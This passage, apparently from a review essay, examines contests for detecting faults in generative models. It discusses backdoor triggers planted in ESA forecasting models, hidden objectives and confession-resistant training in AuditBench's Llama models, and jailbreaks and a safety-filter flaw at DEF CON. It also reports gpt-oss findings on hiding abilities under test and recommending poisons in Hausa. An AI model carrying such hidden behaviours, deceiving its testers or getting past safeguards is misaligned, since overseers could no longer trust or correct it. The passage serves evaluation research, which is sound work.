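|---|---|---|
| Teams registered | 41 | 37 |
| Teams with papers | 9 | 6 |
| Labelled real slices | 200 | 6,400 |
| Real slices in the test | 500 | 2,140 |
| Best kappa | 0.148 | −0.006 (organisers), −0.024 (entrants) |
| Lowest kappa listed | −0.176 | −0.080 |

Even the score of 0.148 is doubtful, because it was the best of 91 entries and the worst was further below zero than 0.148 is above it. In 2026, random guessing on the 2,140 slices would give an accuracy between about 47.9% and 52.1% in 95% of cases, but five of the entrants' eight listed results were below that range. These classifiers had probably learned some feature that was associated with "used" in the labelled slices but with "not used" in the test.

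One team had a kappa of 0.91 during development without using the generated slices. Andrei and colleagues attribute this score to overfitting. Copying can't explain it, because real slices alone contain no information about what the generator copied.

They offer two explanations for the failure in the test: the classifiers were too weak, or the generator left no detectable traces of individual slices. Results from other generators favour the second. *Overview of ImageCLEFmedical GANs 2023 Task* (Andrei, Radzhabov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winners of the first edition called a real slice "used" if some generated slice resembled it more closely than any two real slices resembled each other. This simple rule had an F1 score of 0.80 on a diffusion model. *Overview of the 2024 ImageCLEFmedical GANs Task* (Andrei, Radzhabov and colleagues, 2024) reports that similarity-based entries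 reached 71% accuracy on one of two generators. They did not win because the ranking still used F1, and another entry scored 0.67 by calling nearly every slice "used".

The 2026 contest also had a task in which entrants built generators, which the organisers tested for leaked training data. Using only the distance from each real slice to the nearest generated one, the organisers separated slices used in training from unused ones with an AUC of up to 0.80. Differences between patients may explain part of this, since the training slices came from only 149 people and the unused ones from others. A more direct check would be to train a generator on 100 slices, so that it almost certainly copies, and test whether the entrants' classifiers detect the copying.

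In 2025, entrants had to identify which of five training sets was used to generate each slice, and the best outside team was right 98.8% of the time. This doesn't show that the generators copied any patient's scan. The data included chest, neck and abdominal scans, and if the five sets had different mixtures of these, the body part alone would have been a strong clue.

The failures a contest can find depend on its labels. Every slice in the used-or-unused test is real, so a generator could draw broken ligaments in every image and entrants would have no reason to report it. A developer who wants to find both drawing errors and copying has to set both tasks. For the used-or-unused test, the developer must also set aside a random part of the data before training. If the unused items differ from the used ones in some other way, such as coming from different patients, entrants may find that difference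 instead of the copying.

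## The European Space Agency's contest with deliberately altered language models

In most of the contests above, nobody knew how many faults existed, so nobody could tell how many the entrants had missed. In 2025 the European Space Agency (ESA) held a contest in which the organisers did know, because they had damaged the generators themselves. Planting faults makes it possible to measure recall, the share of existing faults that somebody finds.

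### Pairs of summaries

"Fake or Real: The Impostor Hunt in Texts" ran on Kaggle from 23 June to 23 September 2025. *Fake or Real* (Kaczmarek, Shendy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers had language models summarise articles from *The Messenger*, a journal of the European Southern Observatory. Entrants received pairs of summaries of the same article, one from a working copy of a language model and the other from a copy of the same model that the organisers had altered. They had to pick the "real" summary, meaning the one from the working copy. The "real" summaries were therefore also machine-generated, and entrants could not identify them by their subject or by the choice of model.

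The score was the share of pairs an entrant got right. Judging pairs is easier than classifying single texts, because the classifier only has to score one text above the other. If its scores for the two kinds of text follow normal curves of equal width, a classifier that is right about 84% of single texts picks correctly in 92% of random pairs. A developer testing a new model wouldn't know in advance that exactly one of two texts was bad.

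Entrants could see the summaries but not the models. The organisers kept the alterations secret because knowing them would have made the task much easier. After 20 days the contest had 250 teams and nearly 1,500 submissions. The prizes were $500, $250 and $150, and winners had to share the details of their solutions to receive them.

The organisers supplied two simple rules as baselines. One chooses the summary with the larger share of English words, and the other chooses the summary with the larger share of Latin letters. Both can work because a damaged model may slip into other languages or add emojis. The rules should help with only one of the three altered summaries that the organisers published as examples.

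| Subject of the article | Altered summary | Do the simple rules help? |
|---|---|---|
| Star clusters and the history of the galaxy | Fluent English about dinosaurs | No |
| Early results from the ALMA observatory | Much of the right content, in the style of an excited sales pitch | No |
| Young stars near the centre of the galaxy | Starts well, then breaks down into scraps of several languages and computer code | Yes |

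Kaczmarek and colleagues wanted entrants to discover and label the other kinds of manipulation. But the submission file allowed only a 1 or a 2 for each pair, so a team that sorted the altered texts by kind did not rank any higher for it.

### Why accuracy is not recall

The organisers promised to disclose the alterations after the contest and to write a paper with the winners. No list of the alterations or breakdown of the results by alteration has turned up since. MCML's *Emil Partow Takes Second Place in ESA Kaggle Competition* (2025) names the runner-up but gives no score or method. One entrant's public code, also called *Fake or Real* (yvesemmanuel, 2025), compares the two texts using a network already trained to recognise fake news. The code's description doesn't name any property that separates the texts.

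Without a breakdown by alteration, nobody outside the organising team can calculate recall. The organisers could do so easily, since they know which alteration produced each text. They could list the accuracy of the two simple rules, the best entry and all entries together for each alteration. This would show which alterations a simple rule catches, which need a more advanced method, and which nobody caught.

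Overall accuracy can't replace such a list, because an entry that can't detect one of the alterations can score as well as an entry that can detect them all. Suppose there were ten alterations, each in a tenth of the pairs. An entry that always detects nine of them and guesses on the tenth is right 95% of the time. So is an entry that detects every alteration nine times out of ten and guesses on the remaining pairs.

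### A contest with results for each defect

ESA's previous contest in the same series does have such a breakdown. In the Trojan Horse Hunt, which ran from May to August 2025, the planted defects were backdoors in programs that forecast telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends to Earth. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, explain that the organisers trained a clean model and made 44 altered copies, each with its own trigger. A trigger *T* is a short pattern that, when someone adds it to the input *X*, reappears in the forecast:

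$$f_{\text{altered}}(X+T) \approx f_{\text{clean}}(X) + T$$

Entrants had to reconstruct the triggers. They had all the altered models, the clean model and the clean training data, which was far more access than in the Impostor Hunt. The winner, AmbrosM, tried 35 simple shapes on each model and refined the best one. In a later step, AmbrosM added the candidate trigger to the input, measured how the forecast changed, and used that change as the next candidate. This process can settle on the true trigger because the true trigger reproduces itself.

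The score was the average error as a fraction of the trigger's range, with a maximum of 1. A submission of all zeros scored 0.173, because most triggers affected only one or two of the three channels. The organisers' method scored 0.150 and AmbrosM scored 0.044. Only half of the 217 teams did better than the all-zero submission.

For each of the 44 triggers, at least one submission had an error of 0.044 or less. Kotowski and colleagues mention inaccurate edges and shapes in AmbrosM's reconstructions but no missed triggers, so AmbrosM seems to have found them all. The third-placed team missed one trigger, and a popular public notebook missed four and got eight badly wrong.

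Pooling the entries would still have been worthwhile, because teams outside the top 14 produced the best reconstructions of three of the triggers that decided the final ranking. The organisers could identify these reconstructions because they knew the true triggers. In a search for unknown faults, they would have to test each candidate, which in this contest would mean adding it to the input and looking at the forecast.

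A 45th model had no trigger and served as a check for false alarms. It puzzled many teams, and the runner-up entered zeros by hand because its method did not converge on an answer. The Impostor Hunt had no such control, since every pair contained an altered text.

Even complete recall leaves some doubt about the next defect. If a search misses a share *m* of all defects of a certain kind, its chance of finding all *k* planted ones is

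$$(1-m)^k$$

This chance is below 5% only if *m* is more than 6.6% with 44 defects, or more than 45% with five. So if the Impostor Hunt used only five alterations and entrants recognised all of them, they could still miss almost half of the alterations someone might make. Adding more pairs with the same five alterations would not lower that share.

### Estimating how many flaws nobody found

Planted defects only cover faults that somebody thought of planting. For unplanted faults, organisers could use capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not seen. Ecologists catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have marks.

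Suppose one team finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws. If it has also found half of all the flaws, there are 20 in total:

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12\times 10}{6} = 20$$

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of flaws the two teams found, and *m* is the number both found. Together the teams found 16 flaws. The estimated total is 20, which leaves four undiscovered. This total is sensitive to small changes in the overlap, and would be 24 with five shared flaws and 15 with eight.

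The method assumes that the model does not change between the searches and that someone can tell when two descriptions refer to the same flaw. If one team writes "too many foreign words" and another writes "too many accented letters", the organisers have to decide whether to count one flaw or two. The method also assumes that every reported flaw is real. If two flaws on each list are flukes that the other team does not share, the true counts are 10 and 8, with 6 still shared, and the estimate falls from 20 to about 13. Organisers should confirm each description on fresh data before counting it.

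The teams must also work independently. In the Trojan Horse Hunt, the teams in 15th to 30th place had copied the same public notebook. Comparing their results would have shown a large overlap and falsely suggested that little remained to be found.

Independence is not enough if some flaws are easier to find than others. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the chances that the two teams find a particular flaw, and let bars stand for averages over all *N* flaws. The estimate will then be roughly

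$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{\bar p_1\,\bar p_2}{\overline{p_1p_2}}$$

In a hypothetical contest with 20 flaws, ten are easy to find and ten are hard. Each of two teams has a 90% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. On average, each team finds ten flaws, and both teams find about 8.2 of the same ones, nearly all of them easy. The estimated total is therefore about 12, roughly the number the teams have found between them. The organisers would conclude that the search was almost complete, although about eight flaws remained undiscovered.

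The estimate is instead too high if one team is good at finding the flaws the other tends to miss. If the 90% and 10% are reversed for the second team, the lists share only 1.8 flaws on average and the estimate is about 56. The two classifiers for simulated alignments are closer to this case because they detected different things.

Capture-recapture also does not account for flaws that no team could have found. Kotowski and colleagues note that their altered models behave almost exactly like the clean one when the trigger is absent. In a contest that shows entrants only the outputs, every team would miss such a backdoor unless the organisers happened to use the trigger in a prompt, and the estimate would not include it.

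Organisers who have planted defects can check the method by first using it to estimate how many they planted. If they planted 20 and the method estimates 12, its estimate for the unplanted defects is probably too low as well.

### Searching a language model for hidden behaviour

Auditors of language models usually have more access than the Impostor Hunt allowed. In a 2025 exercise, several teams searched a language model for a hidden objective that Anthropic researchers had planted. An exercise with one planted objective can show which teams find it, but it can't measure recall across different kinds of flaws.

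In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, made-up citations and a secret loyalty to a country. They put each behaviour into four copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, using two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned the altered model and then wrote ten guesses. The search succeeded if any guess was right. They ran the search 16 times for each model and set of tools. The table shows how often it succeeded with some of them.

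| What the searcher had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many texts for the altered model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the altered model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes the first words of the altered model's answers | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
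| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

Two of the three best tools, the first and second helpers, build on techniques from the 2025 exercise. All three use only inputs and outputs, which is encouraging for contests that don't give entrants the model's weights. But unlike Impostor Hunt entrants, the searcher could choose what to ask and could bypass the usual chat format, which many public services don't permit.

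The tools differed in what they helped find, which the average success rates don't show. The searcher identified a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's conversations and in 17 with chat alone. It identified a planted concern with animal welfare in 37 runs with Petri and 60 with chat alone. Petri's average is lower than that of chat alone, but an auditor who dropped it would miss the deference more often. The success rates also overstate how useful the searches would be in practice, because a search can succeed with only one correct guess out of ten, leaving a developer with nine wrong ones to check.

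The searcher's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. On models that had learned it from example conversations, the tools with a helper model brought only modest gains over chat alone, and these largely disappeared when the researchers used the stronger method of training the models not to confess. The behaviours and the searcher were the same in both cases, so a recall figure depends partly on how the organisers planted the flaw.

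### Whether planted defects resemble natural ones

AmbrosM's method in the Trojan Horse Hunt relied on the assumption that a person had designed the triggers, so it began with simple shapes such as steps and square waves. The organisers had included one random pattern to test whether entrants could find something nobody would guess, and only a few top teams reconstructed it accurately. The organisers had also discarded triggers that the models did not learn properly, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

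The errors in the published examples from the Impostor Hunt are cruder than most errors a working language model makes. One of the "real" summaries contains a more natural error, describing globular star clusters as among the galaxy's "youngest members" when they are among its oldest. The sentence is fluent and on topic, and a reader who doesn't know astronomy would probably believe it. But the contest treats everything from the unaltered model as correct, so an entrant who noticed the mistake could only lower their score by acting on it.

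Planting a defect can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules, such as when to buy a car. They gave the altered and original models the same school mathematics problems, which had nothing to do with the rules, and had a classifier judge which model had written each solution. On a scale where 100% means that the classifier cannot tell altered from original models, the altered models scored 46.7%. When Wang and colleagues planted the same rules with a training method based on comparing better and worse answers, the altered models were much harder to distinguish from the originals.

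In a contest based on outputs, this side effect is a form of leakage. If the altered model writes differently about everything, entrants can pick out its texts without noticing the planted defect. Organisers could run the same test beforehand on prompts unrelated to the defect, and plant the defect a different way if the classifier does well.

The side effects of planting a defect can make it easier or harder to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 altered models and found that training on a narrow task leaves signs of the task's subject in the model's internal activity, which would help an auditor who has the weights. Wang and colleagues found the opposite effect with a tool that translates internal activity into words. Across 19 models with harmless planted quirks, the tool revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had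 kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. So recall on planted defects can be higher or lower than recall on natural ones, and organisers can't treat it as an upper limit.

Some natural faults may be particularly hard to imitate. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that its authors had hoped to get reliable examples of lying by training models to lie. They came to doubt this approach because ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does rather than what it believes, and may produce only a reflex instead of deliberate deception. In a contest that used such models, entrants could achieve high recall on the reflex without showing that they could detect deliberate deception.

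Developers could also use their own old models as test cases. If they kept a version with a fault that users reported and engineers later fixed, they could include its outputs without telling entrants. The fault would have arisen naturally, and the organisers would already know what it was. But these faults would all be ones that somebody noticed, so organisers would still need to plant defects of kinds that users rarely report.

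## Public contests to find flaws in language models

Developers can also ask the public to use a language model and report what goes wrong. Entrants submit a written report instead of a classifier, so the organisers get a description of the fault from the start. But people have to decide whether each reported fault is real and how much it matters, because no program can score the reports. The DEF CON hacking conference hosted a contest of this kind in 2024, and OpenAI ran a much larger one on Kaggle in 2025.

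### Vulnerabilities and flaws

At DEF CON in August 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, let hackers test its language model OLMo. A second model, WildGuard, was supposed to stop harmful requests and answers. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people prepared 200 reports in two days, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 they had set aside.

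In computer security, a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, and one working attack proves that it exists. The equivalent for a language model is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model past its safety rules. McGregor and colleagues think this standard fits language models poorly. The models' answers vary from run to run and everybody expects some bad ones, so a single bad answer proves little. Language models also do harm when nobody is attacking them, as when lawyers filed court briefs citing cases that a chatbot had made up.

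The contest asked entrants to find flaws, meaning behaviour outside what the developers intended and documented, and to show that the behaviour was systematic. A flaw resembles a failure mode, but it is judged against the model card rather than reference data. A model card is a document that describes what a model is for and how well it performs.

The winner of the prize for best single submission wrote an account for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In one example it gives, the card claimed that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. A single toxic answer did not disprove this claim, because the card allowed for the model failing to refuse up to 5% of such questions.

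Suppose an entrant asks 200 such questions. If the claim is only just true, the model will fail to refuse about ten of them, and the entrant needs at least 16 failures for a significant result at the 5% level. If the real failure rate is 10%, the entrant has about an 86% chance of getting that many. With only 20 questions, the entrant would need four failures, and the chance drops to 13%. For this reason, on the second day the organisers asked anyone who wanted a large bounty to submit hundreds of samples.

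To taunt the hackers, the organisers had made the card's claims too ambitious to be true. That made flaws easier to find than they would have been with an accurate card.

### The winning report

The winner first earned a bounty for a jailbreak, then asked an organiser what counted as a flaw. The answer led the winner to target the model card. It presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses and did not exclude legal advice, so the winner asked OLMo to summarise laws that don't exist. The answers were easy to check because any summary had to be false. An earlier attempt, which used common misconceptions about real law, had required a close reading of every response.

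The first version of the report had eight prompts, with statistics on how often each one succeeded. The judges asked for 20 different prompts. This was sensible, because running one prompt a hundred times only measures how the model responds to that prompt, and the winner's claim was about legal questions in general.

In response, the Allen Institute added a warning to the card that the model may accidentally give professional advice and is no substitute for a qualified professional. But McGregor and colleagues mention that other documentation, which entrants had not received, already ruled out legal advice. Invented cases had also caught lawyers out before the contest. So the winner had found a gap in the card more than an unknown fault in the model.

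The change to the card also shows a weakness in this definition of a flaw. A developer can remove a flaw by promising less, even though OLMo would still have summarised the imaginary laws. McGregor and colleagues suggest that cards could instead list the uses a developer supports, so that readers would treat all others as unsupported. They report that entrants also found new jailbreaks. They expect the next versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit, but don't describe any specific change to either model.

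### Judging 200 reports in two days

McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to "a mini-peer review". To save time, the judges started with quick checks and sent most reports back at that stage because the fault was not significant enough. The most common problem was that an entrant had given one example of a known kind of failure.

Many entrants were discouraged when the judges rejected single prompts, so the judges introduced a $50 bounty for interesting ones and kept $500 for systematic failures. Entrants then began mass-producing jailbreaks, and at the end of the first day the judges stopped paying the small bounty for them. One security engineer was frustrated by both the early rejections and this change, but kept going and earned two $500 bounties and $1,000 for the best body of work. The engineer's winnings totaled $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. Given the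 amounts paid, at most 12 of the 200 reports earned $500.

The contest software recorded every prompt and answer, which stopped entrants from hiding attempts in which the model behaved well. Spot checks found several reports whose data contradicted their argument. But the software gave entrants no way to label answers as safe or unsafe, which McGregor and colleagues consider the most useful feature to add. The automatic scoring they offered instead was more confusing than useful.

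The judges also found a mistake in the organisers' own setup of WildGuard. It should have guaranteed a refusal when it detected a harmful request, but it instead passed the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse. This made jailbreaks easier, and many reports directly or indirectly reflected it. The fault resembles an artefact because it came from how the organisers assembled the system, not from what OLMo had learned. It would still be a real fault in any product assembled the same way.

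Judging some reports required specialist knowledge. The panel consulted legal experts and had to look up whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. It could not easily grade answers in Japanese or Korean, so on the second day it accepted only reports in English. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the panel could judge everything only because the hackers had such similar backgrounds.

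### OpenAI's challenge on gpt-oss-20b

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) also announced a contest with $500,000 in prizes for finding new safety problems in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. According to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), the contest attracted over 5,900 participants and more than 600 teams.

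Under the rules in *Red-Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), each team could submit up to five findings, with the prompts and outputs needed to reproduce them, and had to explain in writing how it found them. Entrants could examine the model's weights but not retrain it. The judges scored each finding from 0 to 10 for severity, breadth of harm, novelty, reproducibility and the quality of the method. The ten winners received $50,000 each.

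This contest is more useful for diagnosis than most of the detection contests because entrants had to explain how they found each flaw. However, none of the five scoring criteria measured how often a flaw occurs. A finding got full marks for reproducibility if a program could demonstrate it across variations, but that shows only that the entrant's kind of prompt works reliably. Breadth of harm was an estimate of how many people might be affected, from nobody to billions.

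The rules listed nine topics of interest, including deception, sabotage, misuse of tools, data leaks and different behaviour under test conditions. One winning team, from the company Holistic AI (2025) and University College London, found weaknesses that appear only when the model works as an agent, with tools and memory. Another team in the top 20 studied safety rules that the model applies by reasoning about them. Nils Durner received an honourable mention, partly for work on whether the model hides its abilities when it seems to be under test. All three entries are close to the listed topics.

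An entry about Hausa, a major West African language, strayed further from OpenAI's list of topics. Inuwa-Dutse (2025), in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, reports that the model recommended an insecticide and a rat poison for human consumption. The published examples suggest that the model did not know the products' local names. Asked about their health benefits, it described one as the leaves of a tree and the other as an edible locust. Such mistakes are still dangerous, but they call for better knowledge of Hausa, whereas Inuwa-Dutse mainly blames too little safety training. The paper calls the problem "linguistic reward hacking", perhaps because reward hacking was the first topic on OpenAI's list, but it does not examine what the model's training rewarded.

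There is little evidence of how often the model makes this error. Inuwa-Dutse reports that it appeared in 100% of runs, but not how many runs there were. In the paper's survey, 98% of 61 people knew that the products were toxic. This shows that the error would be obvious to many Hausa speakers, but it doesn't measure how often the model makes it.

OpenAI already had a hint of this weakness. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the smaller model averaged at best 75.7% across 14 languages on a multilingual knowledge test, but only 50.1% in Yoruba, another language of Nigeria. Hausa was not among the 14. The entry was still useful because it identified a specific mistake that could kill someone, while the earlier evidence was only a poor average on a related test.

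The judges must have had a heavy workload. Durner reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that there were more than 600 submissions and that the judges were volunteers. There were seven judges, three of them from OpenAI, and the schedule gave them 16 days. If only one judge read each submission, that meant about 86 per judge, with up to five findings in each.

Durner's own entry had two problems that a judge could have noticed only by rerunning the experiment. Durner disclosed afterwards, in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, that one chart in the judged version had used the wrong baseline, which reversed the direction of the effect. The results had also varied a great deal between runs and between the companies hosting the model.

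### Opening the contest on release day

In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, published two days after the launch, Weedon (2025) welcomes the contest but questions its timing and scope. Weedon argues that by releasing the weights, OpenAI gave up the power to enforce safeguards or withdraw the model if harm emerged. Weedon also objects that OpenAI asked for new problems without making clear which ones it already knew about or what it had done about them.

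OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that, after release, it cannot add protections to copies people have downloaded or revoke access to them. The entrants' findings could improve the next model or help people build safeguards around this one, but they could not inform the decision to release it.

In OpenAI's defence, it had also tested the larger model before release by training it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what an attacker could achieve. Outside experts had reviewed the method. One of them, the evaluation organisation METR (2025), counts five of its six most urgent recommendations as implemented. However, these were mostly about how to test the model, and OpenAI did not implement the only recommendation about mitigations.

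The criticism of the timing is mostly right. Letting thousands of strangers inspect the weights amounts to releasing the model, so that part of the contest could hardly have come earlier. But many flaws can be found without the weights, and Inuwa-Dutse used only OpenAI's public website. OpenAI could have offered a chat version for a few weeks first, then retrained the model before letting anyone download it. This would have revealed the model early and perhaps delayed the launch, but those drawbacks seem modest because OpenAI could never recall the model once people had downloaded it.

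Weedon also asked whether findings would lead to real changes or only to documentation. OpenAI had promised to publish a report and a set of tests based on the confirmed findings. More than a year later, there is no sign of either, or of a statement about what the company changed because of the contest. OpenAI has said more about its work with invited testers. An update on its collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes how the company responded to more than a dozen of the institute's reports.

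### Reports compared with classifiers

| | Classification contest | DEF CON, 2024 | gpt-oss-20b, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A file of outputs and reference data | Use of the model | Use of the model, with the weights available |
| Evidence of frequency | Counts in fresh outputs | Hundreds of samples for a large bounty | Reproducible examples |
| Judging | Automatic ranking, then a test of each description | 200 reports in two days | More than 600 submissions in 16 days |
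| What entrants could report | Any difference between the two sets | Any conflict with the model card | Any new safety problem, with nine suggested topics |

A classification contest needs only modest access to the model, which is an advantage before release because the developer can publish outputs and keep the model private. But entrants then see only the answers to prompts that somebody else chose. They could not have found the error about rat poison unless the organisers had thought to ask about it in Hausa. Entrants who write their own prompts bring knowledge that the developer lacks.

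That freedom makes it harder to tell how common a flaw is. A model that invents a summary for 18 out of 20 imaginary laws does not necessarily get 90% of ordinary legal questions wrong, because the entrant chose those prompts for causing failures. In a classification contest, organisers can choose prompts that resemble normal use, so that the share of outputs with a feature estimates how often users will encounter it. An entrant may also try 20 topics and report only the worst, which can look significant by chance. Repeating the test on new prompts of the same kind corrects for this, as it does with feature descriptions.

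Flaw reports take far more work to judge than classifiers do. Facebook's deepfake contest could score 35,109 models automatically, whereas a flaw report needs a reader who understands both statistics and the subject. Organisers can judge attacks automatically if they decide in advance what counts as success. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 models, too many for a panel to read. Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted another contest, which offered $171,800 in prizes. It used an automatic judge that UK AISI had helped to calibrate, and UK AISI's staff reviewed every appeal by hand.

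These attack contests can compare models well. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, reports that at least one attack succeeded on every model, but that the number of successful attacks differed greatly between models. The contests are less suited to finding an unfamiliar kind of fault, because their scenarios define the fault beforehand. A classification contest can rank entries automatically without anyone defining the fault, which is perhaps its greatest advantage over the other designs. However, it needs suitable reference data and also rewards finding harmless differences.

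Leaving the task open does not guarantee variety either. The DEF CON organisers gave little direction, yet the vast majority of reports concerned the safety filter, because hackers like breaking through barriers. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 examples of red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) and concluded that the instructions limit which harms testers can find.

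In one experiment, researchers gave an AI attacker 45 versions of real instructions and recorded 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the risk either very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between. They succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harm. The experiment did not measure whether the attacker found a kind of harm that nobody had named.

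Unlike ESA's contest with altered models, neither flaw contest had a list of the faults that existed, so nobody knows what share of them the entrants found. OpenAI could have tried a capture-recapture estimate, which uses the overlap between teams' findings to estimate the total number of flaws, because teams kept their findings private until the deadline. But the contest gave marks for novelty, so teams had a reason to leave out flaws that others were likely to report. This would have reduced the overlap and made the estimate too high.

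### Contests in 2026

The newer contests with large prizes tend to set a specific target. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026, offering $300,000 for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies. OpenAI has raised the reward in its biology programme from $25,000 to $50,000, but pays it only to applicants it has selected, for a single method that defeats a challenge it has defined. These are searches for vulnerabilities in the DEF CON sense, where one reliable attack is enough.

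Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which took entries from September to the end of November, is closer to a classification contest. Entrants submitted code that predicts whether an AI system answered a benchmark question correctly, and the organisers ran it on responses they had never released. For each question, the code gives a probability *p* of a correct answer. With *y* equal to 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, the Brier score over *n* questions is

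$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Suppose a system gets 90% of questions right. An entry that always predicts 0.9 scores 0.090. Another entrant discovers that the system always fails on one kind of question that makes up 2% of the total. That entrant predicts 0 for those questions and about 0.92 for the rest, and scores about 0.073. When a classifier separates real items from generated ones, spotting a fault that affects 2% of items may raise its accuracy only from 50% to 51%. Here the same 2% accounts for a fifth of the system's errors, so entrants have a much stronger reason to look for it.

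The ten best teams must publish their code to appear in the final ranking. Developers could use that code to work out what kinds of question their systems fail on. But the method only works for questions with a known right answer, so a model that got every benchmark question right could still give dangerous advice in Hausa.

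## Comparing a language model's outputs with a reference before release

Developers can use a classification contest to look for faults without knowing the right answer to each question, but they need reference data. The obvious reference for a DNA simulator is natural DNA, which its sequences should resemble. A chatbot is not meant to write exactly like a person, so its developer has to decide what to compare it with, and that choice determines which faults a classifier can detect.

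### Choosing a reference

The table compares four candidate references. For each, the developer would use the same prompts for the model and the reference where possible, so that a classifier can't tell the two apart by subject.

| Reference | Faults that show | Faults that stay hidden | Harmless differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text written by people | Invented sources, stock phrases, stories that are all alike | Mistakes that people make just as often | Politeness, length, headings, few typing errors |
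| An earlier version of the model | Faults that the latest training caused or made more common | Errors that both versions make equally often | A new layout or tone |
| The same model under another condition | Behaviour that depends on the condition, such as agreeing with whatever opinion the user states | Anything the model does under both conditions | Words that echo the condition |
| Answers approved by experts | False statements, missing warnings, dangerous advice | Errors the experts overlook, and subjects they don't cover | The experts' own style |

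Shortly before a release, an earlier version of the model is probably the most useful reference. The two versions share most of a chatbot's intended differences from a person, so the differences between them come mainly from the latest training. The drawback is that a classifier cannot detect an error that both versions make equally often, and can barely detect one whose rate has changed little. If the old version recommends rat poison in 5% of its answers about Hausa foods and the new one does so in 6%, a classifier relying on this fault can tell the two versions' answers apart with an accuracy of only 50.5%.

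Harmless differences can also be much larger than harmful ones. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a small Qwen language model with a copy trained on risky financial advice. On 500 ordinary prompts, only the altered copy gave harmful advice in 3.4% of the pairs of answers, and the reverse never happened. A classifier that used only this difference would correctly identify which model wrote 51.7% of single answers. The altered copy also wrote much shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens (word fragments) instead of 496, so an entrant could score far better by measuring length.

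Organisers can cut both sets of answers to the same length and remove headings and tables, much as they could blur images to remove pixel-level traces. They could also have another model rewrite both sets in one style, though the rewriting might correct some of the errors.

A developer can test a model's consistency by comparing its outputs under two conditions. For example, they could ask it the same medical questions in English and Hausa, then translate all the answers into a third language so that the original language is less obvious. If a classifier could still tell the two sets of answers apart, the model might be giving worse advice in one language, or the translator might be handling one language worse.

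Only expert-approved answers would reveal an error that both people and earlier models make. To keep the experts' style out of the comparison, the developer could give them the model's own answers and ask them to change only what is wrong. Nearly every difference would then be a correction. The corrections would be useful to read, and a classifier trained on them could look for similar errors in thousands of answers that no expert has read. But expert time is expensive, so expert-approved answers make most sense as a reference for subjects such as medicine, where mistakes do the most damage.

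### Simulated chatbot users

Human behaviour is clearly the right reference when a language model simulates a chatbot's user. Developers use these simulated users to train and test chatbots without recruiting people for every conversation. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested 24 simulated users, of which 22 were general-purpose language models and two were models trained to imitate people.

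The real users came from WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. The researchers took 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. They gave each simulator a summary of what the real user had wanted and let it talk to a chatbot. Another language model then described the user's behaviour in every conversation under six headings, including how the user made requests, gave background information and responded to the chatbot.

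For each simulator and task, the researchers converted the 5,000 real and 5,000 simulated descriptions into lists of numbers. They trained a logistic regression on 80% of them, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over five splits. Accuracy ranged from 90.92%, for the specially trained UserLM-8b on coding, to 99.63%, for a small Qwen model on writing. Even the lowest accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.82 between the real and simulated descriptions.

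To find out which behaviours differed, Mehri and colleagues sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. Write *P*(*c*) for the share of real conversations in cluster *c*, *Q*(*c*) for the share of simulated ones, and *M* for the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is then

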